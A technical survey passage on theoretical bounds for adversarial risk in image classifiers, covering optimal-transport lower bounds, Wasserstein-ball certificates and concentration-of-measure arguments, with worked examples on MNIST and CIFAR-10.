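$$R^*_\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat R^*_\varepsilon-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

Dimension does not appear in this inequality. For the three MNIST digits at a budget of 3, the slack is 0.009 at 95% confidence, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.10 on new images from the same source. A sample can therefore be used to show that a budget is too large for any classifier to withstand fully. A computed optimum of 0 does not show that a budget is small enough, because the true optimum may be much higher.

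Pydi and Jog tried to compensate for sparse data by replacing each image with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. They matched the original images and then applied the formula for Gaussian classes to each matched pair. For the two CIFAR-10 classes at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, this raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.25 when $\sigma$ is half the mean distance between images of different classes.

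For a pair of images exactly at the mean distance, the formula gives a risk of $\Phi(-(1-\varepsilon/\sigma))$, which equals 0.25 at $\varepsilon=3$ if $\sigma\approx9.2$. The noise vector would then have a length of about 510, far longer than the distance of about 18 between the images. Even without an attacker, the formula gives an error rate of $\Phi(-1)\approx0.16$, so the noise alone accounts for well over half of the 0.25.

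A lower bound on risk for smoothed images need not hold for real ones. Adding the same noise to both images in a pair leaves the distance between them unchanged, so smoothing can only raise the optimal risk. The 0.25 bound therefore applies only if the test images also contain the noise, although Pydi and Jog interpret it as a limit on any algorithm trained with this noise.

Kim and Kwon prove a central limit theorem for such estimates, which describes how the sample optimum varies around its own average. A confidence interval based on this theorem would not correct the bias, because that average may be far below the true optimum. For a smoothed version of the risk, they prove a theorem centred on its population value. This removes the bias for the smoothed risk but leaves open how far the smoothed risk is from the original. They also prove that robust classifiers and optimal attacks computed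 from samples converge to those for the population.

### Poor training or sparse sampling?

Dai and colleagues compared their optima with the best certified models on a public leaderboard.

| Data | $\ell_2$ budget | Lowest certified error | Computed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The MNIST optimum at 2.0 must be slightly above 0, since it is 0.0045 for the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone. They conclude that current robust models are far from optimal. But certified error overstates adversarial risk when certificates are loose. Leaderboards also normally measure certified error on test images, whereas the optimum applies to training images.

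The spacing of the data explains the zeros for CIFAR-10. The average distance from a training image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. An attacker with a budget of 1 can bring two images together only if they are at most 2 apart. The optimum of 0 therefore reflects the distances between the sampled images and does not show that a classifier could achieve zero risk on new images.

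Comparing a network's training error with the optimum on the same images avoids this problem. Dai and colleagues did so for CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships, with 1,000 images per class. They trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions. At a budget where the optimum was near 0, the networks' training error under attack was about 0.6, hardly better than the 0.667 of a constant classifier. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested, 1.0. Sparse sampling cannot explain this gap, because there is a classifier that makes almost no errors on these images, even under attack. Either the training method failed to find it or the networks could not represent it.

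By contrast, in the 2021 experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues on two CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training at a budget of 1 reduced the training loss under attack to the optimum of 0. The entire gap appeared on test images, where the loss was about 1, worse than the 0.693 of a classifier that always gives both classes equal probability, and robust accuracy was barely above 50%.

Poor generalisation and loose certificates probably explain more of the 0.6 certified error on CIFAR-10 than a high true optimum does. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values changes each by 0.018, and people would still recognise the photographs. But this argument relies on human perception. The transport calculation cannot settle the question, because at this budget the sample optimum could be 0 even if the true optimum were substantial.

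## Upper bounds from Wasserstein balls around the data

The transport calculations so far give lower bounds that hold for every classifier. Transport can also bound the risk of one trained model from above, by measuring how far an attack moves the data distribution and then bounding the model's loss on every distribution within that distance.

### An attacker who shifts the distribution

Let $D'$ be the distribution of attacked examples. For $p\ge1$, its $p$-Wasserstein distance from the data distribution $D$ is

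$$W_p(D,D')=\Big(\inf_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over couplings that pair only examples with the same label. $W_1$ is the lowest possible average distance between paired points, and a higher $p$ gives more weight to long moves. In the limit, $W_\infty$ is the smallest $r$ for which some coupling keeps almost all pairs within $r$ of each other. The distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ of $D$ form a Wasserstein ball.

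Pydi and Jog proved in 2019 that an ordinary attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ is exactly as strong as one who may replace $D$ with any distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\sup_{W_\infty(D,D')\le\varepsilon}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}[f(x)\ne y].$$

Any ordinary attack turns $D$ into some $D'$. Pairing each input with its attacked version gives a coupling that moves no point further than $\varepsilon$, so $D'$ lies in the ball. Conversely, if $D'$ lies in the ball, a limiting argument supplies a coupling that moves no point further than $\varepsilon$. Drawing $x'$ from this coupling given $x$ is then a randomised attack within the budget that produces $D'$. Liu, Jiao and colleagues prove the same equivalence for continuous losses and real-valued labels in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023).

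$W_p$ never exceeds $W_\infty$, so the $W_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius. Any upper bound on the risk over the $W_p$ ball therefore also holds for the ordinary attacker. Most of the theory uses $p=1$ or $p=2$, for which the worst case has a convenient form. The drawback is that the bound must also cover attacks that no ordinary attacker could make.

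### How much stronger the W₁ attacker is

Suppose the data consist of two equally likely inputs, both classified correctly. One is at distance 0.2 from the decision boundary and the other at distance 1. An input that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

| Attacker | Risk for $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Risk for $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($W_\infty$) | 0 | 0.5 |
| $W_2$ | 0.25 | 0.57 |
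| $W_1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the ordinary attacker cannot move either input to the boundary. The $W_1$ attacker moves only the near input, by 0.2, for an average distance of 0.1. The $W_2$ attacker is limited to an average squared distance of 0.01, which is enough to move half of the near input's probability by 0.2.

The difference also arises with more than two points. In an example from *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017), inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the loss is high from 1 upwards. An ordinary attacker with a budget of 0.02 can push 2% of inputs into the high-loss region. A $W_1$ attacker with the same budget can push in every input above 0.8, which is 20% of them. For a budget of $\varepsilon$, the shares are $\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so the $W_1$ attacker's share becomes a larger multiple of the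 ordinary attacker's as the budget shrinks.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, measured the difference on CIFAR-10 for leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack and 45.46% under a $W_2$ attack. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%. The $W_2$ attack reached these levels only with a loss that stops allocating budget to images the network already misclassifies. Without this feature, but with the loss otherwise unchanged, accuracy at $8/255$ was 79.00%, so the $W_2$ attack looked weaker than AutoAttack.

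### From the worst distribution to a bound

The supremum over a Wasserstein ball involves infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces it to a search over one number. Let $\ell_f(x,y)$ be the loss of classifier $f$, and let the attacker pay a price $\lambda$ for each unit of $\lVert x'-x\rVert^p$. The most the attacker can gain at one example is the penalised loss

$$\varphi_{\lambda,f}(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big[\ell_f(x',y)-\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert^p\big].$$

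The duality theorem, which Lee and Raginsky take from Gao and Kleywegt, states that

$$\sup_{W_p(D,D')\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{D'}\,\ell_f=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb E_D\,\varphi_{\lambda,f}\big\}.$$

By definition, $\ell_f(x',y)\le\varphi_{\lambda,f}(x,y)+\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert^p$ for every pair of points. Averaging over the optimal coupling of $D$ and $D'$ shows that the expected loss under $D'$ is at most $\mathbb E_D\varphi_{\lambda,f}+\lambda\varepsilon^p$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$. By the theorem, the smallest of these bounds over $\lambda$ equals the worst-case expected loss over the ball. In the two-point example with $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the minimum is at $\lambda=1$. The penalised losses are then 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4, so the bound is $0.3+0.4=0.7$, as in the table.

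The penalised loss is a function of a single clean example, so its average over the training set estimates its expected value. Uniform convergence bounds the error of this estimate for all classifiers and prices at once. Two things determine the size of the error:

- The first is the richness of the class of losses, measured by the entropy integral $\mathfrak C=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\ln N(u)}\,du$. Here $N(u)$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every loss to within $u/2$ at every possible input. The approximation must hold even where there are no data, because the attacker may move examples there.
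- The second is the range of prices. Changing $\lambda$ by $t$ can change the penalised loss by $t$ times the $p$-th power of the diameter of the input space, so a wide range of prices adds a term containing the diameter.

If $p=1$ and the loss is Lipschitz, rising by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an attacker facing a penalty of $L$ per unit of distance gains nothing by moving, so larger penalties can be ignored.

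### Two versions of the bound

Lee and Raginsky assume that every loss in the class is $L$-Lipschitz and lies between 0 and $M$. In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) use the $W_1$ ball to apply the method to ordinary attackers, and they weaken the Lipschitz assumption. They require only that, for each classifier and starting example, the loss rises at most in proportion to the distance moved, at a rate that may differ between examples.

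| | Lee and Raginsky | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Worst-case risk of the trained model minus the lowest in its class | Worst-case risk minus its value on the training set |
| Balls | $W_p$ for any $p\ge1$ | $W_1$ |
| Diameter term | $48L\,\mathrm{diam}^p/(\varepsilon^{p-1}\sqrt m)$ | $21\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}/\sqrt m$ |
| Diameter term as $\varepsilon\to0$ | Constant for $p=1$, unbounded for $p>1$ | Vanishes |

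$\Lambda$ is the width of the range of prices that can be optimal. It is at most $M/\varepsilon$, and also at most $L$ if the losses are $L$-Lipschitz. The full bound of Tu and colleagues, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell_f(x_i,y_i)+\lambda_f\,\varepsilon+\frac{24\,\mathfrak C}{\sqrt m}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}}{\sqrt m}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

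where $\lambda_f$ is the lowest price at which no training example is worth moving. At $\varepsilon=0$ both attack terms disappear and the usual bound remains. Lee and Raginsky can also drop the Lipschitz assumption for all but one classifier in the class, but the diameter term then contains $(\mathrm{diam}/\varepsilon)^p$.

In practice the bound needs a ramp or hinge loss. The weaker condition of Tu and colleagues would allow the 0-1 loss if ties count as errors, but the entropy integral rules it out. Two classifiers that disagree anywhere have 0-1 losses that differ by 1 at some input, so infinitely many classifiers would need infinitely many approximating functions.

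Entropy integrals also reintroduce a dependence on the input dimension. For linear classifiers with $\lVert w\rVert_2\le1$ and inputs of length at most $r$, the complexity term of Tu and colleagues is $144\,r\sqrt{d/m}$. With CIFAR-10's dimension and training set size and $r=28$, this term is about 1,000, although the hinge loss cannot exceed 29. The Rademacher analysis of the same classifiers under an $\ell_2$ attack has no such factor, so the $\sqrt d$ comes from the method of proof. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that using Rademacher complexity might remove the factor.

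For deep networks, the complexity term contains the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer, so it grows at least in proportion to $d$. For the three-layer network used as an example for the norm-based PAC-Bayesian bound, with spectral norms of 1 and widths of 100, the complexity term is about 3,700, compared with a PAC-Bayesian slack of 256. The diameter term adds at most 0.8.

Another weakness is the distance that Tu and colleagues use in their classification examples, which treats changing a label as equivalent to moving an input by 1. A $W_1$ attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can therefore flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, although an ordinary attacker cannot change labels. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the worst-case training loss is 1 for every classifier, and the version of the bound based on it is vacuous. Assigning a larger distance to label changes would weaken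 this effect but increase the diameter.

### A certificate for smooth networks

Even the training term is hard to compute for a network, because evaluating $\varphi_{\lambda,f}$ means finding the worst point. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make this step tractable by fixing a large $\lambda$ and using squared $\ell_2$ distance. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L'$ per unit of distance. The penalty $\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$ contributes downward curvature of $2\lambda$ in every direction, so for $\lambda\ge L'$ it outweighs any upward curvature of the loss. The penalised loss then has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find, whereas PGD on an ordinary network is not guaranteed to find the worst point.

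The condition excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. Sinha and colleagues use a smoother activation, the exponential linear unit. Their certificate holds for all weights, prices and budgets simultaneously:

$$\sup_{W_2(D,D')\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{D'}\,\ell_f\;\le\;\lambda\varepsilon^2+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\varphi_{\lambda,f}(x_i,y_i)+\text{statistical error}.$$

Apart from the statistical error, the bound is tightest when $\varepsilon^2$ equals the average squared distance that the penalised attack moves the training examples, and the bound then equals the average loss on the attacked examples.

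On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers, using a penalty parameter of about 0.37, and it reached at least 99% test accuracy. The single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty, which corresponds to a stronger attacker, the condition failed for more than 10%, and they describe the method in that setting as a heuristic like any other. They plot the certificates but don't tabulate them. The plotted curves stay above the estimated worst-case test loss but leave out the statistical error, which they say may be too large for security-critical use.

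The certificate covers only small budgets. If the loss is cross-entropy, a misclassified example has a loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.693$, so dividing the certificate by 0.693 gives a bound on adversarial risk. With $\lambda=0.37$, the term $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ alone makes this bound at least 0.13 for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and at least 0.53 for a budget of 1. The bound is vacuous for budgets above about 1.4. By comparison, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.2 on MNIST can move an image an $\ell_2$ distance of 5.6. Training directly against $\ell_\infty$ distance does not help, because the squared distance is not strongly convex and the guarantee fails.

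The slack from a held-out bound can replace the troublesome statistical term. For a fixed network and penalty coefficient, the penalised loss lies between 0 and $M$, so the simple held-out bound applies with its slack multiplied by $M$. This does not remove the restriction to small budgets.

### Fast estimates and recent results

Bai and colleagues estimate robustness without searching for the worst distribution. For small budgets, an ordinary attack raises the average loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the average size of the loss gradient, measured in the norm dual to the attacker's. If misclassified images have an average loss of 2.2 and correctly classified ones 0.2, an attack that raises the average loss by 0.5 can cause the network to misclassify at most about another quarter of the images. For an 18-layer residual network, this calculation took 0.49 seconds per hundred images, compared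 with 175 seconds for AutoAttack.

The estimate assumes that newly misclassified images resemble those misclassified before the attack, but an attacker may push an image only just across the boundary, which raises its loss much less than this assumes. At $8/255$, the supposed lower bound on accuracy exceeded the accuracy measured under AutoAttack for some networks. The estimate is therefore an approximation for small budgets and does not certify robustness at the standard budget.

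Another approach makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution, so that the worst-case risk over the ball bounds the risk on new data. Kim and Kwon bound the generalisation error of their penalised form of adversarial training by the $W_1$ distance between the sample and the true distribution. This distance is at least the average distance from a new image to its nearest training image. On CIFAR-10 that average is probably several units in $\ell_2$, compared with the usual perturbation budget of 0.5.

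For Lipschitz losses and target functions of smoothness $\alpha$, Liu and colleagues bound the excess adversarial risk by a term of order $m^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$ and a term due to the attack of order $\varepsilon\,m^{-(d+3\alpha-1)/(2d+3\alpha)}$, up to logarithms. For CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=1$, these rates are 0.998 and about $0.0045\,\varepsilon$. As with the class of all Lipschitz functions, the main obstacle is dimension rather than the attack.

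*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with a curve. For each distance $t$, consider the largest rise in loss that a move of length $t$ can cause at any training example. The curve is the lowest concave function that lies on or above these values. Its value at $\varepsilon$ bounds how much a $W_1$ attacker can raise the average loss on the training set. In the two-point example, the curve is $\min(5t,1)$. The bound is 0.5 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, which is exact, and 1 at $\varepsilon=0.3$, where the true value is 0.7.

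The curve exists even for the 0-1 loss, which has no Lipschitz constant. But it depends on the most vulnerable example, so under the 0-1 loss a single correctly classified training image within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary makes the certificate vacuous. Smoother losses avoid this abrupt failure. In Chu's regression experiments, a computable relaxation of the curve was tighter than Lipschitz and gradient-based certificates. The classification experiments examined the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity, which did not grow sharply with depth, width or dimension. To cover new data, Chu's worst-case generalisation bound needs a radius of order $m^{-1/d}$, which hardly shrinks as $m$ grows for images because $d$ is large.

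None of these Wasserstein results, including the two from 2026, gives an informative upper bound on a deep network's adversarial risk on new images at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$.

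## Concentration of measure and when high dimension forces adversarial examples

Concentration of measure, like optimal transport, gives lower bounds on adversarial risk, but it derives them from the shape of the input distribution rather than the distance between classes. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set of non-negligible probability. If a classifier gets such a set of inputs wrong, an attacker can turn almost any input into an error with a small change. Several papers in 2018 used this to argue that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable for broad kinds of data.

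### The Gaussian case

Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, so that every coordinate has variance 1. For a set $E$, let $E^\varepsilon$ contain every point within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $E$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, states that

$$\text{if }\Pr(E)=\Phi(a),\quad\text{then}\quad \Pr(E^\varepsilon)\ge\Phi(a+\varepsilon).$$

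Half-spaces, which lie on one side of a flat boundary, attain equality, so they are the hardest sets of a given probability to reach. For example, suppose a classifier errs whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens with probability 1%. The first coordinate is above $-2.33$ for 99% of inputs, so 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an error. If the classifier instead errs on the 1% of inputs with the largest norm, 99% of inputs lie within about 3.3 of an error for large $d$.

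The distance of 4.65 is the same in every dimension, so dimension matters only if the attacker's budget is measured relative to something that grows with $d$, such as the norm of a typical input. In 3,072 dimensions that norm is about 55, so the attacker needs to move the input by only 8% of its length. The table shows the effect of dimension for a classifier with an error rate of 1%.

| $d$ | Typical norm | 4.65 as a share of the norm | Lowest possible risk for $\varepsilon=1$ | Lowest possible risk for $\varepsilon=0.05\sqrt d$ |
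|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 47% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 3,072 | 55 | 8.4% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 150,528 | 388 | 1.2% | 0.09 | almost 1 |

With a fixed $\ell_2$ budget, dimension has no effect. A budget of $0.05\sqrt d$ lets the attacker change every coordinate by 5% of its standard deviation, and in high enough dimension the combined change has $\ell_2$ norm above 4.65.

### Theorems about an existing error region

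In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study two classes spread uniformly over concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They prove that if a classifier errs on a share $r$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(1-r)/\sqrt d$. This average is largest when the errors form a spherical cap, the counterpart of a half-space. For $r=0.01$ and $d=500$, the distance is about 0.10, whereas two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

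For 60 networks of three designs trained on this data with $d=500$, the measured distances were close to the largest that the theorem allows. In another test, a network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but an attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found none.

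Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend the argument to any space with a known concentration function $\alpha(b)$, the largest probability that can lie further than $b$ from a set of probability at least one half. Let $r$ be the classifier's error rate, and suppose $\alpha(b_1)<r$. If the points within $b_1$ of an error had total probability at most one half, the remaining points would have probability at least one half. The region further than $b_1$ from these remaining points would then have probability less than $r$, too little to contain all the errors, so some error would lie within $b_1$ of a remaining point. This contradicts the definition of the remaining points, which are all further than $b_1$ from every error. The adversarial risk at budget $b_1$ therefore exceeds one half. An additional budget $b_2$ with $\alpha(b_2)\le\gamma$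 raises it to at least $1-\gamma$.

For the standard Gaussian, $\alpha(b)=\Phi(-b)$. With $r=\gamma=0.01$, each step requires a distance of about 2.33, and the total is again 4.65. In other spaces, we usually know only an upper bound on $\alpha$, so the resulting distances are larger than necessary.

The theorem covers uniform distributions on spheres, balls and cubes, and random permutations. It also covers inputs with independent coordinates when the attacker may change a limited number of them. If the error rate is 1%, an attacker can make the classifier err on 99% of inputs by changing at most $3.03\sqrt d$ coordinates, which is about 168 when $d = 3{,}072$ and 1,178 when $d = 150{,}528$. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the required change is of order $\sqrt d$ when distance counts the changed coordinates, but of order $1/\sqrt d$ when distances are rescaled so that typical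 points are about 1 apart. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, in product spaces, an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time if the initial error rate is not negligible.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, treats each class separately and uses a condition from optimal transport. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs in one class. The condition requires that every other distribution $\nu$ satisfies

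$$W_2(\nu,\mu)\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\Vert\mu)} .$$

In other words, a distribution far from $\mu$ in transport distance must also have a large KL divergence from it. Gaussians satisfy this, with $\sigma$ equal to the largest standard deviation in any direction. So do uniform distributions on spheres and smooth images of Gaussians.

To see why this forces adversarial examples, let $B$ be the inputs that the classifier assigns to another class, and let $C$ be the inputs further than $\varepsilon$ from $B$. Restricting $\mu$ to $B$ gives a distribution whose KL divergence from $\mu$ is $\ln(1/\mu(B))$, and the same holds for $C$. Transporting one restricted distribution to the other moves every point further than $\varepsilon$, so by the triangle inequality

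$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1{\mu(B)}}+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1{\mu(C)}} .$$

For $\sigma=1$ and an error rate of 1%, a perturbation budget of 6.07 is enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. The exact Gaussian figure is 4.65, so the general bound is about 30% larger.

### A classifier with no errors

These three results apply only if the classifier already makes some errors. If the error region $B$ is empty, the attacker has no error to reach, and $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu(B))}$ is infinite. On the concentric spheres, a classifier that compares the input's norm with 1.15 makes no errors and withstands every attack smaller than 0.15 in any dimension.

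The required distance grows slowly as errors become rarer. In the Gaussian case, the distance needed to reach an error from 99% of inputs is 4.65 when the error rate is 1%, 7.1 when it is one in a million and 9.4 when it is one in a trillion. The last two rates are too low to distinguish from zero with a test set, yet even 9.4 is only 17% of the typical norm in 3,072 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one per dimension. The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, every coefficient did, and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training examples, 325 coefficients fell outside the range, although the estimated error rate was only $10^{-20}$. Errors in different coefficients cancel on a random input, but an attacker can perturb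 the input in a direction whose coefficient is wrong.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another classifier that can solve this problem robustly, based on a graph that joins nearby points. In high dimension, two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. A suitable distance threshold links the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails because an outer point is typically closer to an inner point, at a distance of 1.64, than to another outer point.

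### Classes that fill the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a result that also covers perfect classifiers. It assumes that inputs lie in the unit cube, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and that each class is sufficiently spread out. Let $U$ be the highest density of one class, relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class, then the probability that a random member is misclassified or has an adversarial example within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

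$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon} .$$

(The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct it to $\pi$, which is the value that the proof supports.)

The proof again expands a set that covers at least half of the space, here the set of all points that the classifier assigns to other classes. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube shows that the points further than $\varepsilon$ from this set have volume at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. Only these points are safe, and a point drawn from the class is one of them with probability at most $U$ times their volume.

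Suppose each of ten classes is spread uniformly over its own tenth of the cube, so $U=10$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is 0.93 for at least nine of the classes, even if the classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. For comparison, the cube's diagonal in 3,072 dimensions is about 55. A similar theorem holds on the sphere, where the distance needed shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

Fawzi and colleagues assume that a generative model produces the data by applying a smooth function $g$ to a standard Gaussian vector $z$. An attack succeeds if the prediction changes. Suppose $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz. Applying the Gaussian inequality to the regions of latent space that correspond to each prediction gives, for $K$ equally common predictions and a step of length $t$ in latent space,

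$$\Pr[\text{prediction changes within distance }Lt]\;\ge\;K\Big(\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\tfrac1K)+t\big)-1+\tfrac1K\Big).$$

With $t=1$, this is 0.68 for two classes and 0.89 for ten. In a latent space of 100 dimensions, a step of length 1 is a tenth of the typical norm. The formula does not include the number of pixels.

The theorem also applies to the true labels, since they too are a function of the image. If it implies that almost every image lies near one with a different predicted label, it implies the same for true labels. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people's labels are stable under small changes to an image, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generative model with a high-dimensional latent space.

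| Result | Data | Attack definition | Applies without initial errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on concentric spheres | Error region | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Error region | No |
| Dohmatob | Classes that satisfy the transport inequality | Missed label | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes with bounded density on a sphere or cube | Missed label | Yes |
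| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of a Gaussian | Prediction change | Yes |

### Attacks on each pixel

The $\ell_2$ theorems are much less informative about $\ell_\infty$ attacks. If a classifier divides the cube at the value 0.5 of a single pixel, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $8/255$ can change the prediction only when that pixel is already within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of uniform inputs. Changing the other 3,071 pixels has no effect on the prediction. On the cube, Shafahi and colleagues' bound for $\ell_\infty$ is the same as for $\ell_2$, so it is vacuous at this budget. They note that some sets come close to attaining the bound, so a better proof would not remove the limitation.

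Dohmatob states a much stronger $\ell_\infty$ result, in which the budget an attack needs falls by a factor of $\sqrt d$, but this result cannot hold for every classifier. One counterexample is a standard Gaussian class in 3,072 dimensions with a classifier that errs when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.11, Dohmatob's corollary limits accuracy under attack to less than 1%, but the actual accuracy is 98.7%. The needed budget falls by $\sqrt d$ only for classifiers that spread their weight over many coordinates.

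### Gradients at initialisation

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued in 2018 that neural networks become more vulnerable as input dimension grows. Their argument is about the networks and does not depend on the data. It uses the same first-order estimate as Bai and colleagues, that a small $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm.

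At the start of training, programmers usually give a unit with $d$ inputs random weights of variance about $1/d$, so that its output has a similar size whatever $d$ is. The weights then have an average absolute value of about $0.8/\sqrt d$ and an $\ell_1$ norm of about $0.8\sqrt d$. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon=8/255$ can move the unit's output by about 1.4 for $d=3{,}072$ and by 9.7 for $d=150{,}528$. If the root mean square pixel value is 0.5, the output is typically about 0.5 in both cases. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights stays near 1, so higher dimension doesn't help an attacker with a fixed $\ell_2$ budget.

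This argument shows that ordinary networks are fragile before training, but it does not rule out a robust network. Training can change the weights, and limiting their $\ell_1$ norm removes the factor of $\sqrt d$ from the Rademacher bounds. Experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether the fragility lasts.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST images. They replaced each pixel with a $b\times b$ block of copies, which multiplies the number of coordinates by $b^2$ and the $\ell_2$ norm by $b$. They prove that the lowest achievable adversarial risk at budget $b\varepsilon$ on the enlarged images equals the lowest achievable risk at budget $\varepsilon$ on the originals. A classifier for large images can average each block, which divides the $\ell_2$ norm of any perturbation by at least $b$, and then apply the best small-image classifier. Conversely, a classifier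 for small images can enlarge them and apply the best large-image classifier.

Networks trained in the ordinary way did not come close to this limit, and they became much more vulnerable as the images grew. After adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the networks roughly doubled each time the image side doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. The initial fragility therefore came from the training method and not from the data.

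CIFAR-10 images have almost as many coordinates as MNIST images enlarged to 56 pixels per side (3,072 against 3,136), but classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which would lower $U$. They did not measure $U$, and poorer generalisation on CIFAR-10 could also explain the difference.

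### How concentrated are real images?

To measure concentration, one looks for a set that contains, say, 1% of the images but is as far as possible from the rest. Any such set limits what a theorem about all classifiers can prove. Gilmer and colleagues searched among half-spaces on MNIST and chose the direction in which the images vary most. The resulting half-space contains 1% of test images and lies an average distance of 6.59 from an image. No such theorem can therefore guarantee that, at a 1% error rate, the average distance from an image to the nearest error is less than 6.59.

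The second and third rows below come from Fawzi and colleagues, who trained a generative model with 100 latent dimensions on each dataset and estimated the model's smoothness. The figures in these rows are lower quartiles of the distance to a changed prediction, divided by the typical image norm. The limit in these rows is the largest value the theorem allows for any classifier.

| Data | Limit from concentration | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
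|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mean distance | At least 6.59 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| SVHN, relative distance | 0.36 | 0.014 | Not given |
| CIFAR-10, relative distance | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 |

The measured distances come from attacks that may miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be even smaller. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network is about 50 times less robust than the theorem allows, and concentration alone cannot explain a gap that large.

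The MNIST networks also contradict a prediction from the spheres, where a classifier close to the theoretical limit can become more robust only by making fewer errors. The adversarially trained network had nearly four times the average distance of the ordinary one but twice the error rate, 1.4% instead of 0.7%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the geometry of spheres alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

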